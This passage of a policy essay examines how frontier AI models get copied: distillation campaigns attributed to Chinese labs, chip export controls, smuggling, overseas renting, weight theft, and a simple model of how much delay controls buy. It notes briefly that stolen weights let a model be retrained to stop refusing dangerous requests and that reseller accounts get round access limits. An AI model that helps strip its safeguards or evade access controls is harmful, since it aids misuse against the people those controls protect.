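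Some copying leaves the student's weights unchanged. *D-Skill* (2026) describes a method that compares how a teacher and a student handle the same tasks and writes down the differences as instructions for the student. The instructions can improve how the student plans, checks its work and uses tools, but they cannot supply abilities it lacks, such as deeper calculation. Ordinary distillation can pass on more, because the student trains on thousands of worked examples and nobody has to turn the skill into rules.

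A company that distils a model still needs many chips, because much of the work remains even once it has a good set of examples. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says that finding suitable questions is often the hardest part and that a great deal of training follows. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the student model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The student has to produce these attempts itself, and according to Interconnects, generating them uses most of this stage's computing power.

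Training a model on another model's answers also requires experienced engineers. Lambert reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that this training sometimes makes the student worse. Much of the skill is probably learned through practice and not written down, which would give established laboratories an advantage over a newcomer with the same set of answers.

In the closest weapons case, Symantec thought a Chinese group might have reconstructed NSA hacking tools after observing an attack. This kind of copying is harder for an AI company to prevent than for the NSA, because the company earns its money by showing its model's output to millions of customers.

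### The allegations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through accounts that broke its rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

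In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign to extract Claude's capabilities. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that the alleged campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

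Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so users there buy access from resellers. These resellers play much the same role as the Hong Kong retailers who pass on parts for Shahed drones, and a blocked account is even easier to replace than a front company.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It says it traced some of the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It also reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The link to the researchers would be much stronger evidence than the switch, because ordinary customers also switch to new models. However, Anthropic has not published the underlying records.

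The totals also come from Anthropic itself, and even SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, warns that nobody has independently verified them. Middlemen serve many kinds of customer, including students and professors who just want the best tools. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Thorbecke that talk of systematic covert distillation through all these accounts was probably overblown.

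An exchange can be anything from a one-line question to a long programming task. In Interconnects, Lambert dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible for a large model but thinks the other two companies' use could have been valuable. He estimates that they collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, at least a thousand times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used. At the $15 per million tokens that Anthropic charged in 2025 for output from its mid-range model, that would cost roughly $2 million to $6 million, which is cheap compared with developing a frontier model. But that many tokens is only a small part of what such a model learns from. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion.

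On 8 September, three American agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai, and says distillation is the core of their development strategy.

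The agencies infer this mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Heavy use suggests that the companies found distillation worthwhile, but they may have managed without it. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They are right to warn against taking the figure for the whole cost of V3, but DeepSeek's own report said that it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

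The advisory's account of DeepSeek must be partly wrong about either the models or the dates. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of American models to train V3 and its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the list includes Claude 3.7 (February 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late September 2025), which all came out later. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, since DeepSeek updated both in 2025. Even so, nobody could have distilled Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025.

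The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Lambert thinks the timing makes it likely that Fable 5 had no effect on K3. The agencies may have intelligence that he lacks, but they have not published enough to settle the matter.

Reuters provides the best evidence from outside the American government and AI companies. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic research into ordinary industrial use. In one paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. The documents leave little doubt that Chinese developers train on output from American models, but they do not confirm Anthropic's counts or show how much the best Chinese models gained from distillation.

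### How much China depends on distillation

On 9 September, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American advisory as baseless. In a statement translated in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), it called distillation a neutral and common technique and accused the United States of double standards, saying that American companies distil Chinese models too. The Foreign Ministry said China's progress came from self-reliance, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP's request for comment.

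The ministry is right that distillation is common. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as widespread in training the year's frontier models, and Anthropic says that companies routinely distil their own models. The American laboratory Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But this does not answer the complaint about access, because Thinking Machines could legally learn from an open model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build competitors.

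The Chinese position was a little softer in private. A US official told Reuters that, at meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

Distillation's contribution to China's progress is much harder to establish. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, including better engineering and model design. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Fox News, in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24k fake accounts*, that the gains were "substantial", but the company could not say precisely how large they were.

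A developer could measure part of the effect by training two copies of the same model, one with answers from American models and one without, and then giving both the same reinforcement learning. Chinese companies may well have run such tests, but they have little reason to publish a result that would support the accusations against them.

Relying on a teacher model can also hold a copier back. The researchers in Shanghai warned that too much distillation could stifle original work, much as the National Academies suspected that copying Western designs had kept Soviet industry out of date. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models. But Interconnects points out that a student model can overtake its teacher. A version of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and Lambert thinks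 this was largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

### Rebuilding from published methods

A company can also train a similar model without the original's weights or answers. In an experiment described in its R1 paper, DeepSeek took a model that had learned only to predict text and trained it to reason using only reinforcement learning, without worked examples from a teacher. The method worked, and DeepSeek published it, although training was less efficient and the result less polished than with a model that had started from examples. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues from this experiment that Chinese companies could continue without American models.

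Beren thinks the main use of distillation is to give a model enough initial skill for reinforcement learning to begin. American companies often get training examples by paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could do the same, but copying from a model is much cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that losing access to the models they copy would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies. Beren's company, Zyphra, also distils other models, so he is not neutral about the practice, but he knows it well.

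It is difficult for a developer to prove that its model learned nothing from a competitor's, because many websites now contain text that models wrote. DeepSeek has acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI models. A developer can therefore train on the output of a competitor's model without having an account with that competitor.

The closest weapons parallel is the gas centrifuge, which engineers in several countries built with the help of Zippe's published reports. A company that can train its own models is in a similar position, because it can keep developing better ones after foreign suppliers cut it off. But a centrifuge plant could be small and cheap, while training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips that it is more like the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. CFG warns that developers may eventually achieve similar capabilities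 with less computing power, which would make the centrifuge a better comparison.

A company can combine these routes by training its own base model with published methods, adding skills by distilling an American model, and then releasing the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the copied skills without needing access to the American model or the ability to train a model.

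## What controls on AI producers can hold back

Running stolen weights, distilling a competitor's model and training a new model all require AI chips, though in very different numbers. Customs officers can also stop chips at a border, unlike files, so the United States has relied mainly on chip export controls to slow Chinese AI and has done much less to control the models themselves.

### Are AI chips a chokepoint?

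Chips are a chokepoint only if copying requires them, few producers can supply them and they are hard to replace. The number needed depends on the method of copying. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for the final training run of its V3 model, which was cheap by American standards, but someone with stolen or downloaded weights may need only one eight-chip server. Chip controls can still limit how widely that person uses the model, since running 10,000 copies at once would take 80,000 chips if each copy needs its own server.

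Very few companies can supply the best AI chips. The American firm Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, explains that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and that the US and Dutch governments have kept these from China since 2019. AI chips also need a very fast type of memory, called high-bandwidth memory, which American rules have barred from sale to China since December 2024.

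China has had some success in replacing the chips. Its best, Huawei's Ascend 910C, is only marginally less powerful than Nvidia's H200, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). But Huawei struggles to make enough of them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

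Huawei's output could fall as a share of Nvidia's even as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei can get from Chinese makers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 figures shows that Huawei would produce about a hundredth of Nvidia's output with Chinese-made memory. In 2026, Huawei can produce more than its domestic memory alone would allow because it still has other supplies. 80,000 Hours estimates that only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips that year use Chinese-made memory, while the rest rely on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only 11 percent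 of Nvidia's output.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* argues that any performance gap due to export controls is unlikely to last long, because such controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading eventually and Chinese memory makers are catching up quickly. The history of the centrifuge supports this view in the long run. But the paper also cites an estimate that Huawei's production capacity will fall from 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2 percent in 2027, which suggests that the shortage will get worse first.

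Developers can also make up for having fewer chips with better engineering. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese companies responded to the controls with more efficient models and software, and with hardware that the rules allowed. As efficiency improves, matching last year's best model takes fewer chips. Chips are therefore a chokepoint for training new frontier models, probably until at least 2028. They are a much weaker chokepoint for reproducing older abilities, and hardly one at all for running a single copy of a finished model.

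### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. The 10 percent figure counts chips by location, and the 5 percent figure counts them by buyer. Neither includes chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, so both understate what Chinese developers can use. 80,000 Hours says that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, but does not explain the figure. Epoch AI's shares by location give a ratio of about seven.

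Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of what China's domestic chips can do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its computing power at about that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is far more than DeepSeek used to train V3, but only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

### Buying, smuggling and renting

Much of China's computing power comes from American chips, and some of the purchases are legal. A 2026 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, replaced a presumption against selling certain chips to China, including the H200, with case-by-case review. The rule limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen anyone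 who uses the chips remotely.

That limit could still allow very large sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China computing power that its own factories could not match until 2028 or 2029. According to 80,000 Hours, however, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying them in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, ordinarily used for gaming and design, which fall just below the American limits. Like China's drone exporters, they found products that a technical threshold still allowed.

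Smuggling also supplies a large share of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. Trade figures offer some support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is large enough to suggest smuggling but does not prove it, because customs services can record the same goods differently.

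Enforcement can reduce this trade. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export chips. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent. Some of the trade may have moved to other countries, but a server full of AI chips should be easier to trace than the cheap transistors in a Shahed drone, because it is expensive and bulky and only a few companies make the chips.

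Tracing could become easier still if officials could locate chips remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after the sale and detect diversion through other countries, but provide no means of doing either. A chip could reveal roughly where it is by answering coded messages from a server at a known location. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that chip cannot be in mainland China. One of the bills before the Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

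But knowing that a chip is in Malaysia does not reveal who is renting it, and 80,000 Hours calls renting the largest of the three channels. Tencent rents chips from the American company Oracle, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway. Most of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

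### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced new limits on this kind of renting. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier has needed a licence since 19 November to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is located, although Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes it as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

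The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. If the 300 servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s, their total was more than three times the threshold.

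The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. Exporters must obtain information about a data centre's customers and their owners. If the data centre won't provide enough, officials will presume that the exporter knew about any Chinese use. The licence requirement also applies if a non-Chinese customer is training a model for a Chinese company.

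American courts may have little power over a company that runs a data centre in Johor, but the company needs more Nvidia chips as it grows. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing future shipments. Because the chips are scarce, the United States has some power over companies outside its jurisdiction, which the missile regime never had over Chinese drone makers.

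The rule has some loopholes. Sites count together only if a network links them as a single resource, so a company might rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. That would be awkward for training one large model but suitable for serving customers or running many small experiments. Chips used only to recommend products or videos are exempt, subject to a report, and an inspector would find it hard to confirm that nobody uses them for anything else. Officials will also consider licences case by case (The Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026), so the rule's effect depends on how many they approve.

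The bureau's legal authority is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity. The bureau had also supported a bill, which the House passed, that would have given it power over remote access. This suggests that the bureau doubted it already had that power.

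The bureau now maintains that a 2023 rule already covered much of this renting. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences to receive chips. This is narrower than claiming that a Malaysian company needed a licence to rent chips to those subsidiaries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along, since data centres had built a business on what appeared lawful.

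### What the Shenzhen summit changed

Donald Trump met Xi Jinping at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. They announced no change to the chip controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. A trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, a date the two governments had agreed on at an earlier meeting.

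China's account of the talks mentioned greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures earlier that week. An obvious option was to let China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled later that month. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip curbs to test the improved relations.

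Changes in American policy may weaken the controls more than any flaw in their design. In January the government made it easier to sell H200s to China, and in November it restricted the renting of similar chips in Malaysia. In its press release, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule. A Chinese company that expects further changes has good reason to stock up on chips whenever the rules are loose.

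### Keeping the weights from thieves

None of these chip rules protects a weights file. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 ways of attacking a developer to steal its weights and proposed five levels of security in *Securing AI Model Weights*:

- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees.
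- Level 4 should stop the routine operations of the most capable state hacking agencies.
- Level 5 should stop those agencies even when the weights are a top priority.

RAND thought that the fifth level was not yet possible and would need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic made one of the clearest public claims about its own security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said its new protections should stop most attackers, but did not claim they would stop a sophisticated insider or a state programme aimed specifically at the company. The claim roughly matches RAND's third security level. Outsiders cannot easily check it, because publishing the details would help attackers.

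One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Copying out a terabyte file at one megabyte per second would take more than eleven days, which gives the company time to notice. The limit works because a model is much larger than an ordinary document. It does not protect against someone who walks out with a hard drive, and it becomes weaker as developers make models smaller.

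The NSA failed to keep EternalBlue and its other tools secret, and an AI company's model weights are harder to protect. The company must keep them on the servers that answer its customers, often in data centres owned by other companies. Strong security still matters a lot, because the company's other protections depend on it. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the company can no longer stop them by closing their account.

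### Export controls on weights

The United States briefly had an export control on model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in January, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train but exempted open-weight models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. The weights control remained in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it.

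Such a control could prevent an American company from selling its weights abroad or storing them in a badly guarded foreign data centre. It could do little about theft and nothing about models that foreigners train themselves. The 2025 rule also excluded closed models that were less capable than the best open one. This was a sensible response to foreign availability, but it meant that every strong open-weight release from China would have reduced the number of American models the rule covered.

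The government can still restrict a model in other ways, as it briefly did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. But a company that cannot reliably tell which customers are foreign may have to block all of them, as Anthropic did.

### Limits on who may use a model

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can decide who uses the model and for what. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly so they could find and repair flaws in important software before others had a model that could exploit those flaws. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September, but Axios reported that the company planned to limit the model's most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers.

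These arrangements resemble the NSA's warning to Microsoft about EternalBlue. They are most useful against individuals and criminal groups, who cannot train such a model themselves. In a state with its own AI industry, they mainly stop companies from distilling the restricted model. Those companies can still train their own, and 80,000 Hours reports that China is expected to have a model as capable as Mythos within months.

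A developer can restrict who uses a model or what the model will do, and these restrictions fail in different ways. If only fifty organisations can use a model, the developer has few accounts to watch, but one careless employee can let an outsider in. If millions of people can use a model that refuses advanced hacking requests, the developer must recognise those requests every time. This is difficult because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. A bank testing its own network, for example, needs to know how someone would break in. Both restrictions also reduce the developer's sales, so it comes under pressure to relax them when a competitor releases a similar model without limits.

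### Making distillation harder

A developer can make distillation harder by revealing less in each answer. Since 2024 OpenAI has shown users of its reasoning models only a summary of the model's working. The full working is some of the best material for training a student model. But the answers are still useful, because a copier can check programs or solutions to equations without seeing how the model reached them, then train on the correct ones.

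Developers can also look for suspicious accounts. Anthropic has described software that detects patterns typical of distillation, stricter identity checks for some kinds of account, and information sharing with other AI companies. There is no sign in its published figures that these measures have stopped distillation. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic now puts Alibaba's total at more than 151 million exchanges in three months, or about 1.7 million a day, up from 640,000 a day in its June letter. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

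Even if Anthropic had blocked 99 percent of those 151 million exchanges, about 1.5 million would have gone through, ten times the number it attributed to DeepSeek in February and far more than the researchers in Shanghai needed. Blocking accounts is therefore more likely to prevent wholesale copying than to protect a narrow skill.

The law has similar limits. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. A ban would also hurt the American developers who use the technique. He would instead punish companies that use fraud to get access on a large scale. He expects this to slow Chinese progress but not stop it. This rule is more practical because officials can look for false identities and hidden payments rather than try to prove what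 a model was trained on.

Moonshot AI's release of its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off a dispute in Washington. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that a model trained on another model's watermarked text can pick up traces of the watermark, so Bessent's claim is technically plausible. Watermarks may help identify who copied a model, but they do not prevent copying.

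Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York and sells cloud services around the world, has more to lose from sanctions than a smaller laboratory that gives its model away. In January 2025 the United States put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on a list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. The restriction may have slowed Z.ai, but the company kept competing and later released GLM-5.2.

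### Restrictions on open weights

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended against restricting open-weight models for the time being. It found too little evidence that the risks they added, beyond those of closed models and existing technology, justified limits. It advised the government to collect evidence and be ready to act if that changed. This position was reasonable when the best open models were considerably weaker than they are now and an American company, Meta, was one of the leading producers.

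Since Kimi K3, the argument has mainly been about Chinese models. Fedasiuk describes one camp in Washington that wants to restrict Chinese models or ban them from American infrastructure because of security risks and stolen intellectual property. Another camp, which includes many software engineers who use these models, warns that a ban would raise costs and hold back American developers. Bill Gurley, a technology investor, argued in the Washington Post that licensing open models would go against the free-market principles behind American innovation.

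A ban on using Chinese models in American power stations or government offices could protect those users from hidden flaws, but it would not stop a criminal in another country from downloading the same models. Restricting the release of American open models would affect Meta, Google and OpenAI, but would leave Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai free to publish theirs. Those who wanted an open model would probably switch to a Chinese one, much as buyers of armed drones switched to Chinese suppliers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that American chip controls limit what China can build but do not stop its open models from competing worldwide.

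Chip controls limit open release somewhat, since Chinese laboratories cannot release a model they lack the chips to train. But the controls also make open release more attractive, because a laboratory short of chips cannot serve millions of customers itself and may gain more influence by letting others run its model. The controls may therefore produce Chinese models that are somewhat weaker but spread more widely.

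Only China's government could reliably restrict the release of Chinese model weights. It might have reason to, because a model that helps criminals break into American banks can also help them break into Chinese ones. A similar shared danger led Russia and the United States to accept common rules for shoulder-fired missiles. But the missiles earned their makers little, whereas open models have given Chinese companies users all over the world. China's account of one summit includes a promise of cooperation on AI, but that is much weaker than an agreement that would require Moonshot to keep its best model private.

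The table compares what each control can do about the four routes to a copy.

| Control | Stolen weights | Open-weight release | Distillation | Independent rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Limit how many copies a thief can run | Limit what Chinese laboratories can train and release, but may encourage release | Slow the student's training | Strongest effect, while Chinese chip output stays small |
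| Weight security | Main defence, but weak against determined states | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Export control of weights (removed in 2026) | Keeps weights out of some badly guarded sites | Open models were exempt | No effect | No effect |
| Limited access and features | No effect | No effect | Delays the start and leaves fewer accounts to copy from | No effect |
| Distillation defences and sanctions | No effect | No effect | Raise the cost of large campaigns, but small ones get through | Sanctions can cut off supplies |
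| American limits on open weights | No effect | Bind American developers only | Remove some free teacher models | Little effect |

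## How much delay controls buy and what it is worth

Chip controls may stop a Chinese laboratory from matching this year's best American model, but the laboratory can often match it a year or so later without more chips, because training becomes more efficient. Producer controls are justified only if governments can tighten them at least as fast as copying gets cheaper, and if the benefit of the delay outweighs the drawbacks of the controls.

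### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever is most advanced at the time. For example, a government might want only a few companies to be able to train the best models, whether in 2026 or 2030. A fixed-capability target is a specific level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid. A government that wants to keep this ability from terrorists must still do so in 2030, when far better models will exist.

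Training the best model costs more every year, so a government that wants to control only frontier models has just a few enormous data centres to watch. If it wants to control a fixed level of capability, it has to watch more and more people, because reaching that level gets cheaper every year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3.

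Running a model of a given ability gets cheaper too. Toner wrote that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. That estimate may have been too cautious. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

Toner imagines that a small nuclear bomb needs less uranium and less enrichment every year. Inspectors would begin by watching mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In reality, the gas centrifuge made enrichment much cheaper but did not reduce the amount of enriched uranium a bomb needs, so inspectors can still track a scarce material.

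Toner's distinction also explains why officials who agree on all the facts may disagree about chip controls. She calls the controls useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand. An official who wants to slow China's best laboratories may therefore find them sensible, while one who wants to keep hacking tools from criminals may find them pointless.

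### A simple model of the delay

A little algebra shows how much time a control might buy against a fixed capability. Suppose that training a model with that capability costs *C* today and that the cost falls by a factor *k* every year, so that after *t* years it is *C*/*k*ᵗ. A copier who can spend *B* has to wait until the cost has fallen to *B*, which takes ln(*C*/*B*)/ln(*k*) years. If a control multiplies the copier's costs by *m*, the wait becomes ln(*mC*/*B*)/ln(*k*) years. Subtracting the first wait from the second gives the delay:

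delay = ln(*m*)/ln(*k*) years

If a model costs $100 million to train and that cost falls by two-thirds each year, a copier with $1 million must wait 4.2 years to afford it. A control that makes training ten times as expensive throughout extends the wait to 6.3 years, a delay of about 25 months. The delay is the same for any starting cost or budget, provided that the copier cannot afford the model at the start.

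Published estimates of *k* range from about 3 to about 60, partly because researchers compare different models and tests, and because some count computing operations while others count dollars. The GPT-3 figures show a tenfold fall over two years, which is √10 a year, or a *k* of about 3.2, but they depend on the claim of a company that sold training. The table gives the delay for four values of *k*.

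| Yearly fall in cost (*k*) | Control doubles the cost | Control multiplies the cost by 10 | Same, but the copier's budget doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months | 25 months | 15 months |
| 6 | 5 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 16 | 3 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 60 | 2 months | 7 months | 6 months |

These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Nobody has reliably measured *m* for any of the AI controls, and the tenfold increase is a convenient assumption.

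The last column allows for a copier whose budget grows. If it grows by a factor *g* each year, the budget meets the falling cost sooner, and the delay shrinks to ln(*m*)/ln(*kg*) years. Budget growth matters most when *k* is low. With *k* at 3, a budget that doubles every year cuts the delay from 25 months to 15. A state that responds to a control by spending heavily on its own AI industry therefore shortens the delay.

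Doubling the delay requires squaring *m*. If making copying ten times as expensive gains 25 months, gaining 50 months requires making it a hundred times as expensive. To contain the capability indefinitely, a government would have to multiply the copier's costs by *k* every year. Over five years, that means raising them 243-fold if *k* is 3, and about a million-fold if *k* is 16. Export licences cannot plausibly do this, so the fourth premise fails for fixed AI capabilities unless progress in training efficiency slows a great deal.

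The formula may understate the delay from chip controls, because it assumes that copiers' costs fall as fast as everyone else's. Part of that fall comes from better chips, which the controls withhold. In the example of the $100 million model, suppose the control does not raise the copier's costs at first but slows their later fall from a factor of 3 a year to 2.5. The copier still loses ten months, and would lose more if he had started further behind.

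The formula also applies only to someone who trains his own model. Someone who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one pays nothing for training, so he can bypass the whole delay. People who will never train a large model can get one when somebody else releases it. For example, if chip controls would prevent a criminal group from training a certain model until 2031, but a Chinese laboratory publishes the weights of a similar one in 2027, the group can have that model in 2027.

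### How far behind open models are

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

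Their test is generous to the open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it did better in at least 5 percent of these samples. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Such comparisons can be close. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5).

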